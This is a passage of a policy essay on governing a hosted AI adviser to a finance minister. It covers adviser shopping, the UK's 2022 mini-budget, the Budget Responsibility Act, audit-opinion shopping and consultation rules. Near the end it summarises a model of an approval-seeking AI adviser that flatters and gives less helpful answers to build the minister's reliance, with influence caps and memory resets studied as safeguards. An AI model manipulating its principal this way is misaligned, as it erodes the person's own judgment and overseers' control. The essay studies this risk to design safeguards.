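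The minister's staff can run a model privately, which leaves no record with an outside company. If the hosted adviser uses an open-weight model, they can download the same weights. A model with 230 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up about 115 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped workstation. They can write a system prompt that tells the model to support the budget, and show the cabinet an approval from "the same model". The cabinet secretary can detect this if he checks the signature, because the private copy has no key from one of the custodian's registered machines. But he has no way to detect a private model if the minister reads its answers without showing them to anyone.

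An aide can also consult other systems for the minister, who can then truthfully say that she consulted only the hosted adviser. Without intending to mislead her, the aide may put the budget to five systems, find four of the replies long and discouraging, and forward the fifth because it is the only one she can use. She would believe that the budget had passed one independent review. A rule that covered only the minister's own accounts would not apply to the aide's queries.

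A principal can get a different answer from any system, including the hosted one, by rewording the question. If the minister asks only for arguments in favour of the budget, a busy cabinet may mistake the list for an endorsement. On the hosted adviser, this is the easiest of the four routes to expose, because the cabinet secretary can check the question the minister hands over against the signed digest. Other services normally provide nothing comparable.

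### What one approval is worth

If a minister asks several advisers and needs only one to approve, an approval is weaker evidence that her plan is good. Suppose each adviser approves a bad plan with probability 0.2 and a good plan with probability 0.8. If she consults one adviser, approval is 4 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one. If she consults five whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, for a bad plan and 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent, for a good one. At least one approval is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one.

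| Advisers consulted | Bad plan gets at least one approval | Good plan gets at least one approval | Odds in favour of "good plan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 49% | 99% | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 67% | 99.97% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 89% | Almost 100% | 1.1 to 1 |

How much this matters depends on how good her plans are. In the earlier example, seven of the ten proposals she cared about most were seriously flawed. A single adviser would approve on average 2.4 of the three sound proposals and 1.4 of the seven flawed ones, so an approved proposal would be sound 63 percent of the time. If she consulted five advisers about each proposal and needed only one approval, all three sound ones would almost always pass, but so would an average of 4.7 flawed ones, and an approved proposal would be sound only 39 percent of the time.

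The cabinet can recover what it has lost if it sees all five answers. Each approval multiplies the odds that the plan is good by four, and each objection divides them by four. One approval and four objections therefore give odds of 4 ÷ 4⁴, or 64 to 1 that the plan is bad. A cabinet that sees only the approval, and assumes the minister asked once, will put the odds at 4 to 1 that the plan is good.

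Even knowing just the number of attempts would help the cabinet. If the minister asks one adviser after another and stops at the first approval, an approval on the second attempt comes with one objection. The two cancel out, so the cabinet has no reason to think better of the plan than before. An approval on the third attempt comes with two objections, and together the three answers favour the plan being bad by 4 to 1.

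These figures assume that the advisers judge the plan on its merits. A private model told to approve everything will approve both good and bad plans, so its approval gives odds of 1 to 1, however careful its argument is. Omitting the loans' due date from the question has a similar effect, because the adviser can't distinguish the dangerous version of the budget from the safe one.

### When the advisers share their errors

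Real AI advisers probably share some of their errors. Suppose the five advisers all give the same answer on half of all plans and answer independently on the other half. Each still approves 20 percent of bad plans and 80 percent of good ones. The probability that a bad plan gets at least one approval falls to about 44 percent (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 67).

| How often the five answer as one | Bad plan gets at least one approval | Odds from "at least one approved" | Odds from "all five approved" |
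|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67% | 1.5 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| For half of plans | 44% | 2.1 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Always | 20% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Shared errors make adviser shopping less effective, because a second system is more likely to repeat the first one's objection. They also make agreement much weaker evidence that a plan is good. If the five systems always give the same answer, five approvals are worth no more than one. If they are certain to match on only half of all plans, unanimous approval still favours a good plan over a bad one by just 5.6 to 1, compared with more than 1,000 to 1 if they are independent. A minister who reports that five chatbots endorsed her budget may therefore have little more support for it than if she had asked one.

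Nobody knows how often current systems make the same mistakes about budgets. The auditors could estimate this by testing several models on their planted flaws and counting how often the models miss the same ones. They should not count one model's answers to five wordings of a question as advice from five advisers, because those answers will probably share more errors than answers from different developers' models.

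### Why second opinions are still worth having

A hosted adviser that objects to 80 percent of seriously flawed proposals misses two of the ten in a year. An equally good second adviser whose errors were independent would catch 1.6 of those two on average. If the two advisers always gave the same answer on half of all plans and erred independently on the rest, the second would catch about 0.8. Either improvement could matter a great deal if one of the missed proposals were the emergency budget.

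A second opinion from another developer's model can also reveal leniency in the hosted model's weights. The minister may notice it months before a divergence audit detects it, because she asks about her real plans.

Second opinions also bring more false warnings. At the rates assumed here, one adviser objects to 18 of the 90 sound proposals in a year, and at least one of two independent advisers objects to about 32. That is tolerable if the minister can read an objection, answer it and go ahead. If every objection stopped a plan, she would have good reason to consult as few advisers as possible.

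The systems that give the most useful second opinions are also the best ones for adviser shopping, because both depend on finding an adviser that makes different mistakes. Banning other systems would therefore block useful warnings as well as convenient approvals, and it could not stop an aide from using a private model. Most of the damage comes from hiding the other consultations, so any legal duty should first concern disclosure. If the minister submits her budget to four more systems and one approves, she can still show the cabinet that approval, provided she attaches the objections from the hosted adviser and the other three.

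## Rules that make the hosted advice hard to avoid

Rules can make it harder for a finance minister to act solely on a softer answer from a private model, though no rule can stop her from asking for one. They can require her to consult the hosted adviser, answer its objections in writing and tell the cabinet which other systems she asked. The fullest test of such rules comes from Britain, where the government announced large tax cuts in 2022 without the usual independent forecast, and Parliament later made such a forecast a legal requirement.

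### Britain's budget without a forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is an independent public body that has produced the British government's official economic forecasts since 2010. In 2022 the law required at least two forecasts a year, and the Chancellor (the finance minister) chose when to publish them. Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022 and made Kwasi Kwarteng her Chancellor. The OBR sent him a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it for any budget statement that month.

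Hughes (2023), then the OBR's chair, released the draft ten months later. It forecast a year-long recession and, on the latest market prices, put average borrowing about £31 billion a year above the OBR's March forecast. The government's margin for meeting its debt target had shrunk from £27.8 billion to £8.8 billion. The OBR also warned of further pressures that would add to the cost of reversing two tax rises.

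The Treasury declined to publish a forecast. According to the BBC's *Treasury refuses to publish UK economic forecast*, the government also turned down an offer to include its help with energy bills, which could cost about £150 billion. Civil Service World's *Treasury refuses to publish OBR forecast alongside emergency minibudget* reported the government's defence that the law required only two forecasts a year. The OBR normally wants ten weeks' notice, but Hughes confirmed in a letter reported by The Independent that a forecast could have been ready in time.

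On 23 September Kwarteng announced £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts in his "mini-budget". The interest rate on 30-year government bonds, known as gilts, rose by more than a percentage point in four days. The Bank of England called the move three times larger than any other on record, according to the BBC's *Risk of £50bn bond sale sparked emergency Bank of England move*. The Bank feared that pension-linked funds would dump £50 billion of gilts, so it pledged to buy up to £65 billion.

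HM Treasury's *Readout of the Prime Minister and Chancellor’s meeting with the OBR* (2022) records that Truss and Kwarteng met the OBR a week after the statement and planned a forecast for 23 November. Both had left office by then. Truss dismissed Kwarteng in mid-October and announced her resignation six days later, after his successor had reversed most of the tax cuts.

### The dispute over the causes

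Many pension schemes had invested in funds that bought gilts partly with borrowed money. When gilt prices fell, these funds had to find cash quickly or sell gilts, and their sales pushed prices down further. *Fire Sales of Safe Assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) estimates the size of this effect by comparing gilts of similar maturity in the same hour, some of which the funds had held heavily before the crisis and some of which they hadn't. At the peak, the heavily held gilts were about 7 percent cheaper. The paper calculates roughly that the funds' selling caused at least half of the total fall in long-dated gilt prices. Their shorter account, *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), attributes the rest to the government's announcement.

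Truss has used other research by Bank of England economists to blame the pension funds. A former Bank official rejected that reading in Central Banking's *BoE and bond vigilantes ‘not responsible for 2022 gilts crisis’*. The Critic's opinion piece *How the Bank broke the Government* blames the Bank for letting the funds grow and for raising interest rates too little just before the mini-budget. But the funds started selling right after the mini-budget, which Wilkins (2024) identifies as the trigger of their distress. The mini-budget therefore explains the timing of the fall, though the funds' weakness helps explain its size.

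*Did Liz Truss Crash the Economy* (Europe Economics, 2025) argues that no economic crash followed Truss's plan, since output grew, unemployment stayed low and gilt yields fell back. That is a fair answer to claims of lasting damage, but weak evidence that the plan was sound, because the Bank of England had intervened and the government had withdrawn most of the tax cuts.

Nobody has separated the effect of the missing forecast from the effect of the tax cuts. Kwarteng already had the OBR's draft, so he knew the public finances had worsened. He refused an updated version, which kept Parliament and lenders from seeing an independent assessment that included his measures. A duty to consult a hosted adviser would likewise achieve little if only the principal read the advice.

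### A duty to consult

Hughes told a parliamentary committee in November 2022 that there was a strong case for requiring a forecast with every budget event except in an emergency (Dunton 2022, *OBR head makes case for rule change after disastrous mini-budget*). A new government later made this law. The Act took effect on 15 October 2024, according to Ross Martin's *The Budget Responsibility Bill*.

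The UK's *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* requires the Treasury to ask the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a forecast before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must notify the Commons Treasury Committee and prepare a report with a costing as soon as reasonably practicable.

HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026) sets the threshold at 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in any year of the forecast. A minister put this at £28 billion for 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Budget Responsibility Bill Debate* (2024). Costs and savings count separately, so a government can't stay under the threshold by offsetting a £30 billion tax cut with a £30 billion spending cut. It also can't stay under by splitting a plan into smaller announcements, because measures count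 together until a forecast has included them.

A measure is exempt from the duty only if it responds to an emergency and the government intends it to end within two years. The Treasury has to explain why it considers the situation an emergency, and the OBR can prepare a report if it reasonably disagrees. The official notes to the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* give the pandemic furlough scheme, under which the state paid the wages of idle workers, as an example of an exempt measure. A temporary tax break for business investment in 2023 would not have qualified, because there was no emergency.

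The Act would have covered the mini-budget's tax cuts. The OBR's draft implies a GDP of about £2,550 billion, so the threshold would have been roughly £26 billion, and the cuts were permanent. Some of the energy help might have been exempt. But if Kwarteng had still refused to ask for the OBR's report, it could have come out after the markets had fallen, and the Act would not have invalidated the tax cuts.

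Ben Zaranko of the Institute for Fiscal Studies called the new duty a "rather theatrical" way of promising not to repeat the mini-budget, according to Civil Service World's *New fiscal framework becomes law as MPs back Charter for Budget Responsibility*. The opposition wanted the duty to cover changes to the fiscal rules too, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Budget Responsibility Bill Committee Stage and Third Reading debate* (2024). The Act covers only measures with a costing, so a government can still loosen its debt target without triggering the duty.

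The October 2026 Budget came with an OBR forecast as usual, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). No government appears to have openly defied the Act, so the Act's record doesn't show how it would work against a Chancellor determined to avoid it.

A duty to consult a hosted adviser could include the British cost threshold, the rule against splitting a project to stay below it, and the power to report without being asked. The audit office would enforce the duty. If a minister skipped the consultation, the office would submit the published plan to the adviser and send the answer to the legislature. The duty would still fail if the minister asked a misleading question or asked after the cabinet had already decided.

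### A duty to give reasons

The rules could also require a principal who goes ahead despite a serious objection to explain why in writing. Britain's Charter contains a mild version of this duty. The government uses the OBR's forecasts as its official ones but must explain its reasons to Parliament if it disagrees with them. A stronger British rule requires the civil servant who heads a department to ask the minister for a written order before carrying out a spending plan she considers improper or poor value. The department normally publishes the order.

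A legislative committee can enforce the duty by questioning the minister. Courts should check only that she gave reasons and that they address the objection. If judges decided whether the reasons were good, they would end up setting the budget.

The duty can easily become a formality. A minister can write that she "has considered the advice and takes a different view", and any chatbot can produce a page of more convincing reasons in seconds. Her reply should therefore contain at least one claim that someone can check later. The finance minister might write, "I expect lenders to renew these loans next June at no more than 5 percent, because three of the four have told the debt office so." The audit office could ask the debt office that week whether the lenders had said this, and report the actual rate the following June.

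Without such a follow-up, a promise can meet a requirement indefinitely. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) criticises Britain's debt target for this reason. Debt has to fall by the third year of a forecast that moves forward every year, so a government can meet the target with promised policies it never carries out.

### A certificate of consultation

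The decision would have no legal effect without a certificate that the consultation had taken place. The cabinet secretary would issue it after checking the adviser's signature on the complete assessment. Until then, the clerk of the legislature would not accept the budget bill and the debt office would not sign the loans.

France has enforced a similar rule. Its constitution requires the government to consult the Conseil d'État, the state's senior legal adviser, on each bill before ministers adopt it, though they are free to ignore the advice. In April 2003 the Constitutional Council struck down a voting threshold in an elections law because the government had changed it after the consultation without asking again. A hosted adviser's certificate should likewise identify the final plan, for example by including a digest of the amount, interest rate and repayment dates. If the minister changes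 any of these, she has to ask again, which is a small burden when an assessment takes minutes.

The certificate carries three risks.

- **A hidden veto.** The custodian could block a decision by withholding an assessment. If none arrives within a fixed time, perhaps six hours in ordinary cases, the cabinet secretary should issue a certificate stating that no advice was available.
- **Harm to outsiders.** If a court could cancel a loan years later because of a flaw in the consultation, lenders would charge more for every loan. The certificate should stop officials from signing without it, but once they have signed with one, the loan should stand.
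- **False approval.** A busy cabinet may take a certificate as a sign that the adviser liked the plan. It should state only that the minister consulted the adviser, and list any serious objections on the first page.

### Disclosing every system consulted

A disclosure rule would require the minister to list every AI system that she or anyone acting for her had asked to assess the plan. The list would include each question, the number of attempts and the full answers, so that the cabinet could judge how much a single approval is worth.

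American companies face a related rule when they change auditors. A company that expects a bad opinion on its accounts may look for a more lenient auditor. Since 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required a listed company to disclose certain consultations it had with its new auditor before hiring it, such as advice on how to treat a particular transaction or what opinion to expect. The company must also report recent disagreements with its old auditor, which then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's report.

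*Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) found that American companies changed auditors more often after an unfavourable opinion, but that those that switched were no more likely than those that stayed to get a clean opinion the next year. This comparison can hide a benefit from switching, because companies that switch are often in trouble and might have got an even worse opinion from their old auditor. *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) therefore estimated what opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to switch. Unfavourable opinions would have been more common, which suggests that the companies' choices helped them obtain better ones.

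*Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) studied companies whose auditors had just expressed doubt that the companies could stay in business. Companies were less likely to dismiss the auditor if their audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, was more independent of management. Better-run companies may have had more independent committees, so this doesn't prove that the committees made the difference. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of independent directors, rather than executives, to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor at listed companies.

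Companies still shopped for opinions. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied Lennox's method to opinions on companies' internal controls issued in the United States after the 2002 Act. They found signs of successful shopping, mainly where audit firms competed hard and among companies that dismissed their auditor late in the reporting period. None of these studies isolates the effect of the 1988 disclosure rule.

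Another gap in the American rule is that it covers only the auditor the company hires, so a firm that gave an unwelcome answer and didn't get the job goes unmentioned. A minister's list of AI systems would be almost useless if it named only the one whose answer she used.

The cabinet secretary would collect the list, and the audit office would investigate suspected omissions. Deliberately leaving out a system should count as misleading the cabinet. But a private model may leave no record that the audit office can reach, so the rule depends heavily on honesty and on the fear that a witness or, as at Krafton, a lawsuit will reveal the model's use.

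Late disclosure has little effect on the decision. On the day of the mini-budget, someone asked the OBR for its preparatory work. The ICO, Britain's information regulator, later gave the OBR 35 days to comply or risk contempt of court. The OBR published the draft ten months after the request, when Kwarteng had long been out of office.

A rule that covers too much would discourage leaders from asking for criticism. The reporting duty should therefore apply only to decisions that already require consultation, and only to systems that assessed the plan or drafted arguments for it. The minister wouldn't have to report a translation or a question about last year's inflation. The cabinet should see the list of reported systems before it votes, and the public could see it later with the secrets removed.

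### Giving the hosted adviser better data

The hosted adviser could have access to information that no public chatbot has, such as the state's daily cash balance, the debt office's talks with lenders or the central bank's reports on weak banks. Other systems would then give less useful answers, so the minister would have a practical reason to return to the hosted one. The institutions that own the data would use access controls and secrecy law to keep it from other systems.

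The OBR has a legal right to government information, but the Treasury has not always provided it. In early 2024 departments were on course to overspend their budgets by £9.5 billion, after allowing for reserves and expected underspending, according to HM Treasury's *Government response to the OBR review of the March 2024 DEL forecast*. The OBR later found that the Treasury had not shared this, and that it would have forecast higher spending if it had known. A finance ministry could leave a hosted adviser uninformed in the same way, so the central bank and debt office should send their data straight to the adviser rather than through the finance minister's staff.

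The OBR also failed to keep its own forecast secret in November 2025, when it put the entire document online before the Chancellor had begun her Budget speech. A minister called this a very serious breach, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025), and Hughes resigned as chair within days, according to the OBR's annual report. A hosted adviser that held every sensitive figure in one place would be an attractive target for spies and bond traders.

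The minister also knows many of the secrets herself and can type them into a private model, though typing them into a public service could break the law. Governments should never withhold data that ought to be public just to give the hosted adviser an advantage, because then neither independent economists nor the cabinet could check its warnings.

### Similar standards of candour across providers

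If other AI systems were about as likely as the hosted adviser to point out serious flaws, a minister would gain less by shopping for another adviser. Suppose she can choose among five independent systems that each approve a bad plan 40 percent of the time. The chance that at least one approves it is 92 percent. If a common standard halves each system's approval rate, her chance falls to 67 percent, which is still better than even.

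A regulator could set a minimum rate at which AI advisers must object to flaws planted by experts, and publish each provider's result. Government departments could refuse to buy systems that fall short, which is easier than regulating every chatbot. The standard should also cover one-sided answers. A minister may legitimately ask for the best arguments in favour of her budget, but the answer should include a line stating that she asked for only one side.

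Common auditing standards, the nearest precedent, bind all the audit firms in a country, yet companies in Britain and the United States still appear to have found lenient auditors. Standards for AI would be weaker still, because they would not cover a model that the minister's staff run privately.

Such a standard should cover only whether a system reports the flaws it finds. If it prescribed particular economic forecasts or methods, all the systems would start to make the same mistakes, and a second opinion would lose most of its value.

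### Advice good enough to be wanted

All these rules work better if the principal wants the advice anyway. Governments have one strong reason to value an independent fiscal body, because lenders may trust its figures more than theirs. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites estimates that fiscal rules monitored by such a body reduce government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average. It calculates that this would be worth £37 billion to £55 billion a year to Britain.

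That range is probably too optimistic for a single year. It applies the lower rate to the whole national debt, but a change in lenders' trust affects only new and renewed loans. Countries that set up independent fiscal bodies may also have been more careful with money to begin with. And the estimates cover rules and institutions together, so they don't measure the value of an adviser alone. But even a small effect could interest a minister. If a published assessment lowered the interest rate on a loan of 6 billion by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 6 million a year.

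Timing also affects whether a minister uses the advice. Curtice and colleagues describe how the official forecaster in the Netherlands publishes figures in spring and again in August, and ministers use them to prepare the September budget. A warning can improve the budget if it arrives while the minister is still choosing between loans, but on the eve of the vote it can only embarrass her. She should therefore be able to test early drafts with the hosted adviser without creating a public record. The formal duties should begin when she submits a plan to the cabinet.

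This measure needs no enforcement, so it is the only one that can still work when the principal controls everyone else. It fails if she cares more about approval than about being right. It can also tempt the custodian to soften the adviser's warnings to attract more questions, which is another reason to keep the custodian's budget fixed.

### Companies, parliaments and rulers

All the formal measures depend on someone who can refuse the principal or penalise her. Regulated companies have several such people. A banking supervisor could refuse to let a bank pay a large dividend without a certificate, and shareholders could sue over a false disclosure. Independent directors can dismiss the chief executive, unless he controls the board.

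Fewer outsiders have authority over a parliamentary government, and a majority can repeal the rules. But the government still faces opposition members, courts, journalists and lenders, who don't all answer to the same person. In 2022 Kwarteng was legally free to proceed without a forecast. The political damage came from the bond market and his own party's MPs, and the press contributed by reporting the missing forecast before he spoke.

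| Measure | Regulated company | Parliamentary government | Ruler who controls courts and press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | Regulator can fine the company | Audit office can report to the legislature | Nobody can compel him |
| Duty to give reasons | Directors and shareholders can challenge them | Committees and the press can challenge them | He can publish anything, or nothing |
| Certificate | Supervisor can block the transaction | Clerk or debt office can refuse to act | His own official signs it |
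| Disclosure of other systems | Lawsuits can expose omissions | Leaks and inquiries can expose omissions | Witnesses risk punishment |
| Better data | The company owns most of its data | Central bank can supply the adviser directly | He can order the data sent elsewhere |
| Common candour standard | Works for purchased systems | Works for purchased systems | He can have his own model built |
| Advice worth wanting | Works if mistakes cost the executive | Works if lenders or voters react | Works only if he wants the truth |

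A ruler who controls the courts and press could also misuse the measures by having a loyal official certify every decision and then telling foreigners that an independent AI had reviewed it. Foreign lenders could ask to verify the signatures themselves and refuse to lend if he wouldn't let them. That gives them some influence over a ruler who needs their money, but hardly any over one with oil revenue or banks at home that must lend to him. An outside body invited to host an adviser for such a government should probably decline unless it can publish the objections without his permission.

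### The finance minister's budget, and a decision in two hours

Suppose the finance minister's country has a GDP of 500 billion and her subsidy costs 6 billion, or 1.2 percent of GDP. A British-style threshold would require her to consult the adviser. But a threshold based only on cost would miss a plan to borrow 4 billion for three months, which could be more dangerous than borrowing 6 billion for ten years. The duty to consult should also cover any plan that requires the state to renew more than, say, 0.5 percent of GDP in loans within a year.

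Before the cabinet meets, she would submit the final plan, receive the warning about refinancing, write her reply and list the other systems she has asked. The cabinet secretary would then issue the certificate, with the refinancing warning on its first page. The cabinet could still approve the subsidy and the loans that day.

Suppose that on a Sunday evening the country's largest bank tells her it can't open in the morning. Foreign markets open in two hours, and she wants to guarantee its deposits before then. The British exception would let her act first and commission the analysis later, which makes sense when a full forecast takes ten weeks. The OBR has produced less detailed reports at shorter notice, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury and OBR confirm emergency budget preparations began in July*, but not within two hours. A hosted adviser can answer in minutes, so an emergency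 is a good reason to shorten the question and postpone the full written reasons, but not to skip the consultation. The times below are examples.

1. In the first 25 minutes, her officials and the central bank write a one-page question that lists what they don't yet know.
2. The adviser's assessment is ready by minute 30. It warns that a guarantee without a limit could cost more than the state can borrow.
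3. She and the prime minister have until minute 90 to read it, speak to the central bank's governor and decide. She answers each serious objection in a sentence.
4. The cabinet secretary issues an emergency certificate, and she announces the guarantee before the markets open.
5. Within a day, the adviser assesses the guarantee again with the bank's full accounts. She gives the legislature complete reasons within three days, and the guarantee lapses after 30 days unless the legislature approves it.

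The second assessment matters because the first relies on whatever facts her officials could gather in 25 minutes. If the adviser is out of service that evening, the certificate records the outage, and she decides without its advice. The audit office later checks the custodian's logs to see whether someone switched the adviser off.

The two-hour limit will tempt her to add other measures. While the cabinet is worrying about the bank, she could present the subsidy and its short-term loans as part of the same rescue, much as the British government announced permanent tax cuts alongside help with an energy crisis. Each measure should therefore have to qualify as an emergency on its own. The deposit guarantee qualifies, but the minister promised the subsidy long before the bank failed, so it needs an ordinary certificate and has to wait until Monday.

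## Objections to an adviser that its principal cannot change

The finance minister could reject the arrangement even if she trusted every signature and audit. Some of her objections apply even when the adviser works well and the custodian is honest, so a legislature should weigh them before it passes the statute.

### Who may choose a leader's counsel

Voters elected the minister's government to carry out a programme, but they had no say in choosing the custodian. Leaders usually pick advisers who share their aims, because good advice depends on what the leader is trying to achieve. If the adviser's warning appears on the first page of a certificate, an unelected agency has gained some influence over the budget. Bertsou and colleagues, in a chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), relate this kind of shift to technocracy, or decision-making led by experts.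 They argue that AI may move decisions away from citizens and their representatives and make those decisions harder to question.

The usual reply is that the adviser only advises. The minister still chooses all her other advisers, and she can read the warning and go ahead anyway. The elected legislature creates the custodian and can abolish it. The objection is weaker in a company, because the chief executive already answers to the directors who hire the custodian.

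But a minister who is legally free to overrule advice may still find it too risky. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a case in which nonbinding advice changed decisions. Judges in Kentucky decide whether a defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. They could already see an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk, and in June 2011 a new policy began recommending no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Lenient decisions in those cases rose by 50 percent. After allowing for the possibility that some judges had ignored the predictions until the policy required them to look, Albright attributed a 30 to 40 percent rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendations themselves. The most likely reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits another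 crime.

Elections seem to strengthen this effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Courts may also punish people for departing from an AI's finding. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people, who judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. A finance minister faces similar blame if she overrules a warning and the lenders refuse to renew, because newspapers will report that the adviser warned her. She is less likely to be blamed for obeying a mistaken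 warning and dropping a good subsidy, because nobody will know it would have worked. She may therefore obey some warnings that she has sound reasons to reject.

The same research suggests two ways to reduce this blame. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked at a scan once after the AI flagged it, but only 53 percent blamed one who had looked twice. A written reply to each objection could protect a minister in the same way, by showing that she took the warning seriously. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were also more forgiving when they knew the AI's error rates.

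The custodian should also publish error rates, but carefully, because a minister could use the overall rate as an excuse to dismiss the most reliable warnings. At the rates used earlier, the adviser objects to eight of the year's ten seriously flawed proposals and to 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of those 26 objections, or 31 percent, are right, and a minister who knows this can overrule one without looking reckless. But seven of the ten proposals she cares about most are flawed, so an objection to one of those ten is right about 90 percent of the time.

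Deferring to the adviser can be better than overriding it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But a bail algorithm makes the same kind of prediction thousands of times, so its designers can count its mistakes, while emergency budgets are too rare to measure an adviser's accuracy this way.

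The public may also distrust the arrangement. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Trust in government was higher when a description covered only the benefits of AI than when it covered human officials (3.71 against 3.21), but people also felt less in control. Trust fell below the level for human officials when people were also told that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that nobody could properly contest its decisions or that nobody could see how it reached them. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale. People might react less strongly to an adviser than to the administrative AI in the study, but a custodian that presents its adviser as permanent and beyond challenge would invite the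 same reaction.

Legally the adviser only advises, but in practice it will have some power over the minister, much as an auditor or a fiscal council does. That power is easier to defend if the adviser describes a danger without giving a verdict on the plan. In Kentucky, the judges already had a prediction, and their decisions changed because a recommendation was added to it. The adviser's power is also easier to defend if each newly elected legislature votes on the published instructions.

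### Reliance that grows with use

A second objection is that an adviser which can only write may still come to control the person who reads it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published a mathematical model of this in August 2026. In each round, a person does what the advice directs with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance, ε, then changes:

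εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η measures how strongly a message builds dependence, for example through flattery, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, a minister who follows the advice 40 percent of the time will have a reliance of 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 44 percent, in the next round.

The adviser in the model aims for approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The less helpful answer gets less approval in that round. But Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, so extra reliance raises approval in every later round. Building reliance therefore increases the adviser's total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough for the later gains to exceed the initial loss.

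In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units and raises reliance from zero to 1 percent, which yields 0.01 units in each later round. The adviser values each round at 95 percent of the one before.

- In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later rounds are together worth 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097. That is less than the cost, so the adviser simply answers.
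- In a session of 16 rounds, the extra round brings the total to about 0.102. The investment now pays, and the best strategy for the adviser is to build reliance.

Oberman's formulas imply that if the sessions never ended and reliance never faded, the adviser would send 64 such messages in a row and stop once reliance reached about 47 percent. A more patient adviser would go further. A safety check at launch can't prevent this, because each message is harmless alone and reliance grows only afterwards. An unchanged digest can't prevent it either, because it describes the adviser and not the minister's habits.

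One of the two safeguards Oberman examines is a cap on influence, which limits the share of decisions that can follow the advice, whatever the adviser writes. A ministry could imitate one by settling every fifth minor proposal without the adviser. In the example, a cap of 20 percent guarantees the person at least 80 percent of the value she could secure alone. But a cap usually leaves the adviser with a reason to build reliance up to the limit, and it can't reverse decisions already made, such as the short-term loans once the minister has signed them. If the cap is 10 percent and the adviser pushes in every round towards a mistake that nobody can undo, the chance of having avoided it after 20 rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

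A memory reset ends the relationship before the investment yields a return. In the example, resetting after 15 rounds eliminates the incentive if reliance returns to zero each time. But a reset doesn't erase a minister's trust in the adviser, so she may start each new session with high reliance. It also can't undo past decisions. Neither safeguard restores skills that officials have lost through disuse, a loss Oberman leaves out of the model.

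Oberman chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and tested no real adviser, so 15 rounds can't be taken as a safe limit for an actual session. Unlike the adviser in Oberman's model, the hosted adviser doesn't learn from the minister's approval while it runs, and the custodian's budget doesn't depend on pleasing her. But the adviser's developer may have trained it on users' ratings, so it may already have habits that encourage dependence.

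The model also assumes that people either follow the advice or ignore it. It leaves out a minister who reads the warning about refinancing and devises a third plan, such as a smaller subsidy with five-year loans. She ought to use objections this way, and having to reply in writing encourages her to. The model fits better if she stops thinking for herself and signs whatever the adviser has let through.

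Even if an adviser never exploits the principal's reliance on it, that reliance leaves her worse off if someone later takes control of the adviser. The more she depends on it, the more anyone would gain by taking control of the custodian. To track her reliance, the ministry could have her record a provisional decision before she opens each assessment. The audit office could then report each year how often she changed her mind after reading the assessment, and how often she did so without giving a reason of her own.

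### Values that the supplier chose

Developers train their models to favour certain values, such as safety and honesty, in a process known as alignment. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (March 2026) argued that organisations which rely on a supplier's model for decisions inherit those values and can't renegotiate them. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that a model can realistically produce after alignment. Better instructions can change the model's advice within that range but can't widen the range.

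Park represents the limit as a budget for how far a model's choices can move from its usual ones. If the model normally picks an option with probability p, then reversing its preference requires a budget of at least:

κ = ½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))]

This is 0.51 when the model picks the option 90 percent of the time, 1.61 at 99 percent and 2.76 at 99.9 percent, so a strong preference is much harder to reverse than a mild one.

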